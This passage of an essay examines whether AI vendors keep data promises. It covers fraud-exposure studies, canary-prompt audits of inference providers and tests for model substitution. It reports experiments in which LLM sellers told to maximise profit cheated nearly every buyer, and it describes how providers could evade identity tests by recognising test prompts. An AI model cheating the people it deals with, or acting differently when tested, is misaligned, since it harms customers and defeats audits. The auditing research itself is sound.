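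Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more data on illnesses and found that the health result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in Southern California's history had begun before the grades appeared, so illness could have fallen afterwards even without them. They also found the same apparent improvement in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. Their criticism is mainly about illness, so restaurants may still have become cleaner. But inspection scores are weaker evidence of this than hospital records would have been, because an inspector who knows a bad grade will hurt a restaurant may mark more generously.

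Customer ratings may also help. Erlei (2025) reports in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that online ratings improved outcomes in a field experiment on computer repairs by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), but letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not.

Both cases depend on someone being able to observe quality. A hygiene inspector can inspect the kitchen, and a computer's owner can at least see whether it works again. Customers who rate an AI service can judge only its replies.

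### AI models as sellers and buyers

Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, to play sellers in a one-round version of the market that Dulleck and colleagues had designed. The sellers had no future business to protect, so the experiment isolates the effects of other safeguards. When the model also played the buyers, all of them traded if sellers were liable and none did otherwise.

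Human buyers were more trusting, but less so towards AI sellers. With neither liability nor verifiability, 66% of them approached a human seller, while between 44% and 50% approached an AI seller, depending on what data the model had been given. Their caution was justified, because Erlei had told the AI sellers to maximise their own profit, and they always chose the cheap treatment. With liability, 77% or 78% of buyers traded, whether the seller was human or AI.

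In another part of the study, human sellers could have the model act for them with an objective they chose, such as maximising their own profit or the combined payoff of seller and buyer. When buyers could see the chosen objective, the market achieved 74% of the possible gains, compared with 52% when they couldn't. With disclosure, the share of buyers choosing a profit-maximising AI seller fell from 53% to 11%. These figures are for the version without liability or verifiability. With liability, disclosure made no significant difference.

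This result may not apply to companies that publish the principles guiding them or their models. Erlei guaranteed that the objective shown to buyers was the one the model had received. Sellers also didn't know that buyers might see it, so they had no reason to choose an attractive objective for show. A vendor's public statement of its principles has neither safeguard, and Erlei notes that such disclosure may need regulation behind it to be more than "cheap talk".

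Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested reputation by having copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trade with each other for 16 rounds. With neither liability nor verifiability, sellers told to maximise their own profit undertreated essentially every buyer who needed the expensive treatment, whether or not buyers could recognise individual sellers. Sellers given no objective undertreated almost 100% of these buyers when anonymous and 87% when recognisable. Sellers told to care about fairness or the combined payoff undertreated fewer than 7%.

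The AI buyers paid attention mainly to prices and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. When sellers maximised their own profit and buyers could recognise them, each group of four buyers earned a total of about $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by never trading. If companies let AI agents choose their suppliers, a vendor with a bad reputation might therefore lose less business than it does now. Newer models may be better at avoiding sellers that cheat, and a company could tell its agent to avoid suppliers with a bad record.

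### What carries over to promises about data

The buyers in these experiments had more evidence than an AI vendor's customers do. A student whose seller undertreated them lost the 10 points and knew it immediately, whereas customers usually see no such sign of secret training. If reputation did little to stop undertreatment, it would presumably do even less to stop secret training, given the same stakes.

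But a student who cheated risked losing a few points from one buyer, while an AI vendor could lose many large customers after a single news report. The experiments show the danger of a low p in the honesty condition, but they provide little evidence about λ, the share of the trust rent that an exposed vendor would lose.

Buyers traded more with sellers they could recognise, even though those sellers undertreated them about as often as other sellers did. This result probably does carry over to AI vendors, so a vendor's long list of loyal customers is weak evidence that it keeps its promises.

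The poor result for verifiability probably doesn't carry over to data promises, where verification could be much more useful than it was in the laboratory. A customer who can see which repair the mechanic did still may not know whether the car needed it, and the theory relied on well-chosen prices to solve that problem. The manufacturer with the confidential supply contract doesn't have that problem, because if it could see everything the vendor did with the file, it would know whether the vendor had kept its promise. There is also a hint in the 2011 experiment that verifiability helps reputation work. When both reputation and competition were present, undertreatment was 64% without verifiability and 36% with it.

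In the laboratory, the software enforced liability perfectly by removing the option to undertreat, so liability's success there is not evidence that lawsuits would work. A court can act only after someone has found a violation and can prove it, and Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that real liability rules need a verifiable outcome. Secret training often produces no outcome that the customer could show a judge. The closest equivalent to the laboratory's liability rule would be a computer system that prevents the vendor from keeping or reading the contract.

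## How broken promises come to light

If a vendor secretly trains on the manufacturer's supply contract, probably only the vendor's employees know. The manufacturer finds out if one of them talks, a court or regulator makes the vendor open its files, or the vendor admits it. Outsiders can also test the service for traces of the contract, with mixed success. The best evidence on how hidden misconduct surfaces is from accounting fraud, which is discovered often enough for researchers to study.

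### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded the weak ones, and read around 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. For Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

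In 64 of the cases, the company's own governance exposed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table lists the main groups that exposed the other 152, with an assessment of whether each could notice secret training on customers' files.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Could they notice secret training? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Yes, if they work with training data |
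| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | Only from public clues |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Only from public clues |
| Journalists | 13% | Usually only if an insider talks |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Yes, if they can inspect the vendor's systems |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Not from the accounts |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | Only after opening an investigation |
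| Law firms | 3% | Only after a court orders disclosure |
| Shareholders | 3% | Only from public clues |

Short sellers and analysts can catch accounting fraud by finding inconsistencies in companies' published accounts. AI vendors publish nothing comparable about their training data, so exposing secret training would depend much more on employees.

### What employees risk by speaking

Employees who expose their company usually suffer for it. Among those in the fraud cases who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of all the employees who spoke up hid their identity. They had all decided that speaking up was worth it, so those who kept quiet may well have expected worse treatment.

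Employees expose more fraud when they can be paid for it. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether heavier regulation or flatter hierarchies in healthcare could explain the gap, but the gap remained. An engineer who reported an AI vendor for training on a private manufacturer's contract could not claim such a reward, but might be able to if the vendor had also deceived a government customer.

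OpenAI gave its departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet. The pseudonymous blogger aysja (2024), in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, dates the practice to 2017 or earlier. A Vox report, quoted by Willison (2024), made the terms public in May 2024. The agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

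Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported on documents leaked to Vox that had the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Some employees had been pressured to decide within a week.

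The terms stayed secret for about seven years, even though departing employees received them. According to the blogger Zvi (2024), in *OpenAI*, everyone signed until one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. The terms soon became public. Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The effect on staff lasted longer. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee said they were free to criticise the company but had been unsure whether they could say that the ban had ever existed, so they asked HR for permission first.

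Other confidentiality agreements remained. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered an open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, who wrote that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. The letter gave few details about these concerns. The agreements could explain the lack of detail, but the signatories may also have had no specific misconduct to report.

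### What journalists can find

Journalists have more to gain from exposing a company than its employees do. Dyck et al. compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. Within a year, 18% of the 17 had been promoted, compared with 10% of their colleagues, and none had been demoted, compared with 12%. The sample is small, but it suggests that journalists have an incentive to expose fraud, though they have difficulty getting the information.

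The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The breach became public in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting, when two people spoke to the Times anonymously.

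This was a data breach, and nothing suggests that OpenAI broke a promise to customers. It still shows that a company's whole staff can know something embarrassing for more than a year before the press reports it. A violation might leak sooner, since employees may feel a stronger duty to speak when their company has wronged its customers. But a company secretly breaking its promises is unlikely to announce it at a staff meeting.

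After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI later fired him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company denied firing him over his security concerns. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cites a report that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but the firing may still have discouraged colleagues who were thinking of speaking up.

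The same week, an outside engineer exposed a different problem without help from insiders. Morris reports that Pedro José Pereira Vieito found the Mac version of ChatGPT storing users' conversations unencrypted, and that OpenAI then fixed the problem. Vieito could find this because the app runs on the user's own computer, but he couldn't have inspected OpenAI's servers in the same way.

### What courts can uncover

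Courts can compel companies to produce evidence they would not volunteer. In August 2024, several authors sued Anthropic over its use of books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. He held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In a similar case against Meta, court filings contained messages in which employees discussed downloading books from a pirate library.

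These downloads, which didn't break a promise to customers about their files, show that employees can keep quiet about a lab's data practices for three or four years and that a lawsuit can then bring out the details. Engineers who would never call a journalist may have to hand over their messages and testify under oath.

The manufacturer would find this route much harder than the authors who sued did, because it would need a reason to sue over a contract that no model has ever reproduced. If its agreement with the vendor requires arbitration, the proceedings will usually be private. Law firms exposed only 3% of the frauds in the American study, even though they profit from winning such cases. They seem better at extracting details once someone suspects wrongdoing than at finding the first clue.

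Lawsuits also raise false alarms. On January 21, 2025, a customer sued LinkedIn, alleging that it had used paying members' private messages to train AI models. The complaint relied on a privacy policy change from the previous September and on LinkedIn's statement that a new opt-out setting would not affect earlier training. Nine days later, the customer dropped the case. According to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed* (2025), his lawyer said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it did not train on the messages.

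The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence that the accusation was wrong, since a law firm with a promising case against a rich company has strong reason to continue. But the public never saw what LinkedIn showed the lawyers. *LinkedIn Exposed Premium Members' InMail Messages to Train AI Models* (2025) notes that the court documents give no reason for the withdrawal, and the customer remains free to sue again. People who read about the lawsuit but missed its withdrawal may still believe that LinkedIn trained on private messages. In the honesty condition, such cases raise f, the chance that an honest vendor suffers from a false accusation.

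### Regulators and the company's own admission

Regulators risk little by exposing a company, but they need the legal power to inspect it and a reason to use that power. Industry regulators exposed nearly twice as many frauds as the SEC, whose job includes policing securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues suggest that industry regulators come across evidence during their normal work. A regulator that routinely inspected how AI vendors store data could come across violations the same way.

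New duties can also change who finds misconduct. After the Enron scandal and a new auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Part of the increase may reflect the general alarm at the time. Still, half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

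A company may also disclose its own conduct, though often only in part. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without naming its sponsor. On December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then pointed out that many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the company's role. The post also included a second-hand report that OpenAI had the answers.

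Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI confirmed in a reply that OpenAI had access to much of the collection. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing this, and that the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

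None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems, but said that his organisation could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own tests. Epoch AI's later results differed from OpenAI's, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent explanations, including more computing power and a different selection of problems.

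One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written agreement would reassure them, because they didn't know how anyone would check it, and added that developers often don't notice what they are training on. Another commenter worried that OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model without technically training on them. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own even the statements of the holdout problems, so Epoch AI still couldn't test a model on questions that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Within about two months, publicity revealed who had access to the problems, but the promise not to train on them remained as hard to check as before.

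### How much stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the share of frauds that nobody exposes. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and about a fifth of America's large public companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for frauds like Enron's.

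The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003, so no company could have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been as honest as other companies and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of their frauds. On these assumptions, the share of frauds that surfaces in normal times is

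(rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients)

For instance, if fraud came to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies, the share would be one third. The study's best estimate from the real data is also one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

The assumption about honesty holds up fairly well. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct before the scandal, and the gap in exposed fraud disappeared in 2004–2006. The assumption that scrutiny uncovered everything is surely too strong. If some frauds at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden, less than a third of frauds normally surface.

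The estimate gives a rough value for p, the yearly exposure probability. A one-third chance of exposure over the study's 25 months is equivalent to about 18% a year. At that rate, the hypothetical vendor with a discount factor of 0.9 would stay honest if exposure cost it a fifth of its trust rent, but not if it cost a twentieth.

For secret training, 18% is probably much too high. The law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and a new auditor knows what to look for. Nobody is similarly required to check an AI vendor's training data, so most violations might stay hidden even after a scandal as big as Enron. The researchers are more cautious about misconduct outside the accounts, such as price fixing. They estimate 47% for a broader group of frauds that includes such misconduct, but treat this as an upper limit because the extra scrutiny probably missed many cases of misconduct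 outside the accounts.

A better estimate for AI would need a similar accident that suddenly exposed some vendors to intense scrutiny but not others. The lawsuits over books come closest, but the plaintiffs chose whom to sue partly on the basis of existing suspicions, so what they found at those companies can't be generalized to other vendors.

### Promises that leave nothing to assess

Even when companies make promises to a government, they may publish little evidence of keeping them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had signed voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 points and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored on a point only if those publications showed that it had kept that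 promise.

Companies received just over half of the points on average. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme to detect insider threats. The average may overstate how well the companies did, because those that made no audio or image models automatically received points for promises to label such content.

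A zero does not mean a company broke its promise. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and describing security measures in detail can help attackers. Wang and colleagues also found some promises too vague to assess properly. They ask, for example, what would count as "advancing privacy". If no particular conduct would break a promise, there is no violation for anyone to expose. "We will not train on your files" is much clearer about what would break it, even if customers can't check it.

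### What a clean record is worth

A vendor with no scandals may have hidden its violations well, so how much its record should reassure customers depends on how likely a violation is to come to light. Suppose a customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a vendor secretly trains on its customers' files, and that such training would have a 5% chance of coming to light each year. If we ignore false accusations, an honest vendor is certain to have a clean record after five years, but a cheating vendor still has a 77% chance of one. After five clean years, the customer should therefore lower its estimate only from 50% to 44%.

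If a customer initially sees a 50% chance that a vendor is secretly training on its data, and such training would have a 20% chance of being exposed each year, five clean years would lower the customer's estimate to 25%. If the annual chance of exposure were 1%, they would lower it only to 49%. Clean records are thus most informative where violations tend to surface, but customers worried about secret training most need reassurance about violations that are likely to stay hidden. A vendor's statement that it has never had a privacy scandal means little unless customers also have some idea of how one would have come to light.

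### Are AI labs good at keeping secrets?

The more people know about a violation, the more likely one of them is to talk. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, a secret shared by 10 people would have about a 5% chance of coming out within a year, and one shared by 200 people about a 63% chance. But people's decisions to talk are not independent. An exit agreement can silence a whole group, as OpenAI's did for years, and one person's refusal to sign can then free everyone else to speak.

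Few people may need to know about secret training. A small team could copy customers' files into a training set under an innocuous name, and colleagues who later trained the model might never check where the data came from. Labs also have good reasons to restrict access to their data, such as preventing theft and protecting customers' privacy, but these restrictions reduce the number of employees who could notice a violation. Some cloud companies have also concealed their failures.

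People who work at AI labs often move to competitors or start their own companies, which should make secrets harder to keep. Former employees have less to fear from an old boss once they have a new job, and less to lose once they have sold their shares. But easy job changes also let unhappy employees leave instead of speaking up. Dyck and colleagues concluded from the Enron case that the best way for an employee to protect their reputation was to leave quickly and say nothing.

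Press attention probably helps a great deal in exposing broken promises at the largest labs. In the 2009 study, journalists had exposed 13% of the frauds, or 24% when frauds with larger fines and settlements were given more weight. Of the 11 frauds that daily news outlets uncovered, 10 appeared in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. Such newspapers may spend months on a tip about OpenAI or Google. They are much less likely to do so for a small inference provider, a company that runs AI models for others, often models it did not build. Litigation is similarly uneven because lawyers prefer defendants who can pay.

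The chance of exposure therefore seems to vary widely between promises and vendors. A large lab that trains on pirated books should expect exposure within several years, since many rights holders have the motive and the means to sue. Secret training on business customers' files leaves outsiders much less evidence. For a large lab, a 5% chance of exposure per year seems a reasonable guess, though the evidence would also fit 1% or 10%. At 5%, the hypothetical vendor with a discount factor of 0.9 stays honest only if exposure would permanently cost it at least 22% of its trust rent. Even the threat of losing every customer might not keep a small provider honest if no journalist follows it.

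## What planted secrets and other outside tests reveal about AI services

Customers can sometimes detect misconduct by an AI vendor themselves, without waiting for an insider, a journalist or a court to expose it. They can plant a secret in the data they send and see whether anyone uses it, or test the replies for signs of a cheaper model. These tests can catch misconduct at small companies that no newspaper follows. They are much worse at detecting whether a vendor secretly trains on a customer's data, such as a manufacturer's supply contract.

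### How a planted secret works

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether anyone reads the contracts it sends to AI services A, B and C. It opens an empty cloud account and creates three passwords for it. It then sends each service a copy of the contract containing a different password, and makes sure the passwords appear nowhere else. If someone later tries the password sent to B, somebody has read B's copy. Security researchers call such a secret a canary.

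If the manufacturer plants a different password in every request and records the model, route and privacy settings used, a single login attempt with one of those passwords can identify which request leaked. False alarms are rare because people are very unlikely to guess a long random password.

Missed leaks are a bigger problem. If a thief tries only one in every 1,000 stolen passwords, 200 canaries give an 18% chance of detecting the theft, and 2,000 give about 86%. Someone who reads the contract for its prices and ignores the password will not trigger the canary.

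### The Dragos study

Dragos, an American company that specialises in securing industrial systems, ran a very large test of this kind between July and November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that canaries planted in two million prompts revealed three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the prompts contained unique web links and working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which logged every attempt to use them.

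The researchers also traced where the prompts went. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any computer that fetched it revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Some requests contained deliberate mistakes to trigger error messages. Each company along the route wrapped the error message it received in one of its own, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

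Requests often pass through several companies because many customers buy through a router, a service that sends each request to one of many inference providers. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request.

#### Theft by outsiders

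*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated back to mid-July. Dragos had sent the provider with the largest breach a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short windows in late October. The attackers copied all of those requests and tried some of the keys within hours. The breached providers were also handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

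In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, but this doesn't prove that the providers had stored prompts they had promised not to store. In the largest breach, the attackers obtained keys even from requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, which suggests to Dragos that the attackers were copying requests on arrival. If the attackers in the smaller breaches worked the same way, the providers could have kept their ZDR promises and still lost the data.

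#### Collection by intermediaries

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets the request, some sellers offered models at very low prices, switched on logging and read what came in. They seem to have been individuals working from home. One person in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's servers with them.

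A careful customer could have ended up with these sellers by accident. Dragos found a router that was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

Coin Insider covered a separate test of 28 paid routers, bought through online shops, and 400 free ones. Seventeen routers touched AWS keys the researchers had planted, and nine inserted malicious code. This suggests dishonest intermediaries are a minority, though a customer has no easy way to tell which are dishonest.

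#### Disregard of privacy settings

Evidence about one Chinese AI lab bears more directly on broken promises. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. They also opened about two thirds of the links in requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that host the lab's models.

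송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that someone opened test links 40 to 130 hours after they were sent in prompts to models made by the Chinese company MiniMax. Whoever opened them must have kept at least the links, whereas opening a link immediately could be part of an automatic safety check that stores nothing.

In another case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in stored data. KBY Technologies concludes that this person had a copy of the full prompt, but a log containing only links would have been enough to find it.

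Dragos's write-up doesn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose systems exposed data from users who had opted out of storage.

#### Which services the study covered

Dragos described its targets as widely used AI services but did not name them. They included routers, hosting companies, a marketplace, large American providers and the Chinese lab's models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, mentions that one of the large American providers opened a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search engine might revisit a link for innocent reasons, but customers may not expect it to keep links from their requests for that long.

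It isn't clear whether the researchers tested any direct business contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the study isn't evidence for or against those companies. Dragos considers buying directly from the model provider the option with the least exposure. This seems right, if only because fewer companies see the prompt, but buying directly doesn't show customers how the provider behaves.

### What the companies replied

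Several companies published explanations after the study appeared. The table draws on Cornelißen for the first three and on *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* for MiniMax.

| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent accidentally published an access token. Someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for passwords and keys | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
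| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the company's full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them | Some requests to MiniMax models, with no dates given |
| MiniMax | Its security monitoring extracted links from requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them | Some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones |

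MiniMax also said it had switched off this monitoring on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links and found no sign that outsiders had seen prompts or replies. If the explanation is true, the company still kept part of some requests that customers had marked for zero retention. Deleting the links was presumably right for those customers, but it leaves less for an outsider to check. But Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of these models as exposed.

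Responsibility is hard to assign. Novita or a router may have promised a Novita customer that nobody would keep its prompts. If so, when a routing error sent the prompts to MiniMax, the customer didn't get what it had agreed to, even if nobody intended this. At Together AI, the terms may have allowed storing samples from customers who hadn't chosen zero data retention, in which case losing those samples would be a data breach but not a violation of the terms.

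### Why a triggered canary doesn't prove training

A triggered canary proves that data leaked, but not why. 林 (2026), in *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰*, quotes the Dragos researchers as saying that a provider whose logs an intruder copied looks exactly like one that sells its logs. Customers who want to punish only dishonest companies would need to know which had happened.

The study provides even less evidence about training. A lab that opens a stored link might be looking for malware, improving a search engine or preparing training data. The Feishu chat most likely shows employees investigating Dragos's complaint, since Dragos had given the provider part of that link. Nothing Dragos reported distinguishes a lab that trained on the prompts from one that merely failed to delete them.

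A vendor could also train on two million prompts without triggering a single canary, because the training software would process the AWS keys as text and never try to log in with them. Passing a canary test is therefore reassuring about theft and snooping by staff, but almost irrelevant to whether the vendor is secretly training on prompts.

### How OpenRouter responded

OpenRouter, the best-known router, acted three days after Dragos published. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers, notified all customers who might have been affected, and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the access points through which providers offer particular models. The findings didn't show any breach of OpenRouter itself.

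This punishment was fast and severe by the standards of the honesty condition. A removed provider immediately loses every customer it had through OpenRouter, including those who would never have read about the study. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that OpenRouter offers models from more than 80 providers. It can therefore drop three of them without losing much, which makes the threat of removal credible. A small provider that could survive bad press may not survive losing its main source of customers.

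But OpenRouter did not name the three providers it had removed, and it is unclear whether they were the three that Dragos had found to be breached. Companies that buy directly from the removed providers therefore couldn't react to the removal. For a provider with many direct customers, the loss from exposure may have been small.

Some honest providers may also have been penalized for the conduct of others. As a precaution, OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from some endpoints that the researchers had not flagged. Their providers can regain it by giving OpenRouter suitable assurances and passing a validation, so the loss should be temporary. Still, like a false accusation, it reduces the reward for keeping promises. If OpenRouter also removed providers merely for being hacked, providers have a stronger reason to improve their security, but also to keep quiet about breaches they discover themselves.

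Rašić argues that the providers broke their promises and OpenRouter was left "to hold the reputational bag". That may be unfair to a company that hadn't been breached, but it gives routers a reason to check their suppliers. OpenRouter is adapting the Dragos method to test continuously, and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Repeated tests should raise the chance of catching anyone who steals or reads prompts, but they will work less well if providers learn to recognise them. In the test that Coin Insider covered, two routers already used triggers designed to evade detection.

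### Tests of whether a service runs the advertised model

Even a genuine model's replies vary, so a tester who suspects a vendor of substituting a cheaper model has to compare the whole pattern of replies.

Suppose a genuine model begins 60% of its replies to some prompt with "The", while a cheaper substitute does so 40% of the time. With 10 replies from each, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be chance. With 100 from each, that difference would be almost three times the typical random variation, and two sets of replies from the genuine model would rarely differ that much.

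Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses the full text of the replies. It measures how similar the service's replies are to each other, how similar a trusted copy's replies are to each other, and how similar the two groups are. With a similarity score k, replies x from the service and replies y from the trusted copy, the test estimates

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

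If both groups of replies come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. If the service runs a different model, its replies resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted copy's, and the result is positive. Gao and colleagues recommend a version with a simple score that compares two texts position by position. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times out of four.

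Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven, or 35%, produced replies that differed from those of the model Meta had released. If all 31 had been genuine and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two would have failed. Most of the 11 therefore did differ from Meta's release, though not necessarily because anyone wanted to deceive customers. A provider may compress a model to make it faster, add a hidden watermark to its text, or make a software mistake.

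In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could beat such tests by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising test prompts and answering them with the promised model. In the example with the word "The", a provider that used the substitute for one reply in five would shrink the difference from 20 percentage points to 4. The tester would then need about 25 times as many replies to be equally sure. Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting subtle substitutions. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many vendors don't reveal them.

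The failure rate seems to be higher among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 without the official restrictions. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. In an audit of three of the services, 45.83% of the model identity tests failed. This figure doesn't apply to the official vendors, because the audit treated their replies as genuine.

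Even a large difference may be a false alarm. *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, a company's blog post, compares the patterns of models' one-word answers. It reports a distance of about 0.14 between two runs of the same model, 0.23 between the same model at two providers, and 0.46 between different models. When the company added long hidden instructions before its test questions, GPT's pattern shifted like that of a different model. Resellers often add such instructions, so a tester may accuse a reseller of substituting a model when it has only changed the prompt. The blog post is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the problem is probably real.

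These tests also need a trusted copy of the model to compare against. Anyone can download Llama and run it, but customers cannot obtain the files for OpenAI's closed models. They can only compare OpenAI's replies with a reseller's or with OpenAI's own earlier replies. If the replies get worse, the cause may be an innocent fault. In September 2025, Anthropic attributed weeks of complaints about Claude's quality to three software bugs and denied ever reducing quality because of demand.

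The 11 failures in 2024 suggest that a test doesn't discipline providers if few customers run it. If a router or a reviewer tested every provider each week and published the results, reputation would probably work better here than it does for most promises about data.

### Catching crawlers that ignore the rules

Website owners can also set traps for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. Owners can list which crawlers may read their site in a file called robots.txt, and many AI companies say their crawlers follow it. But a company can disguise its crawler as an ordinary visitor.

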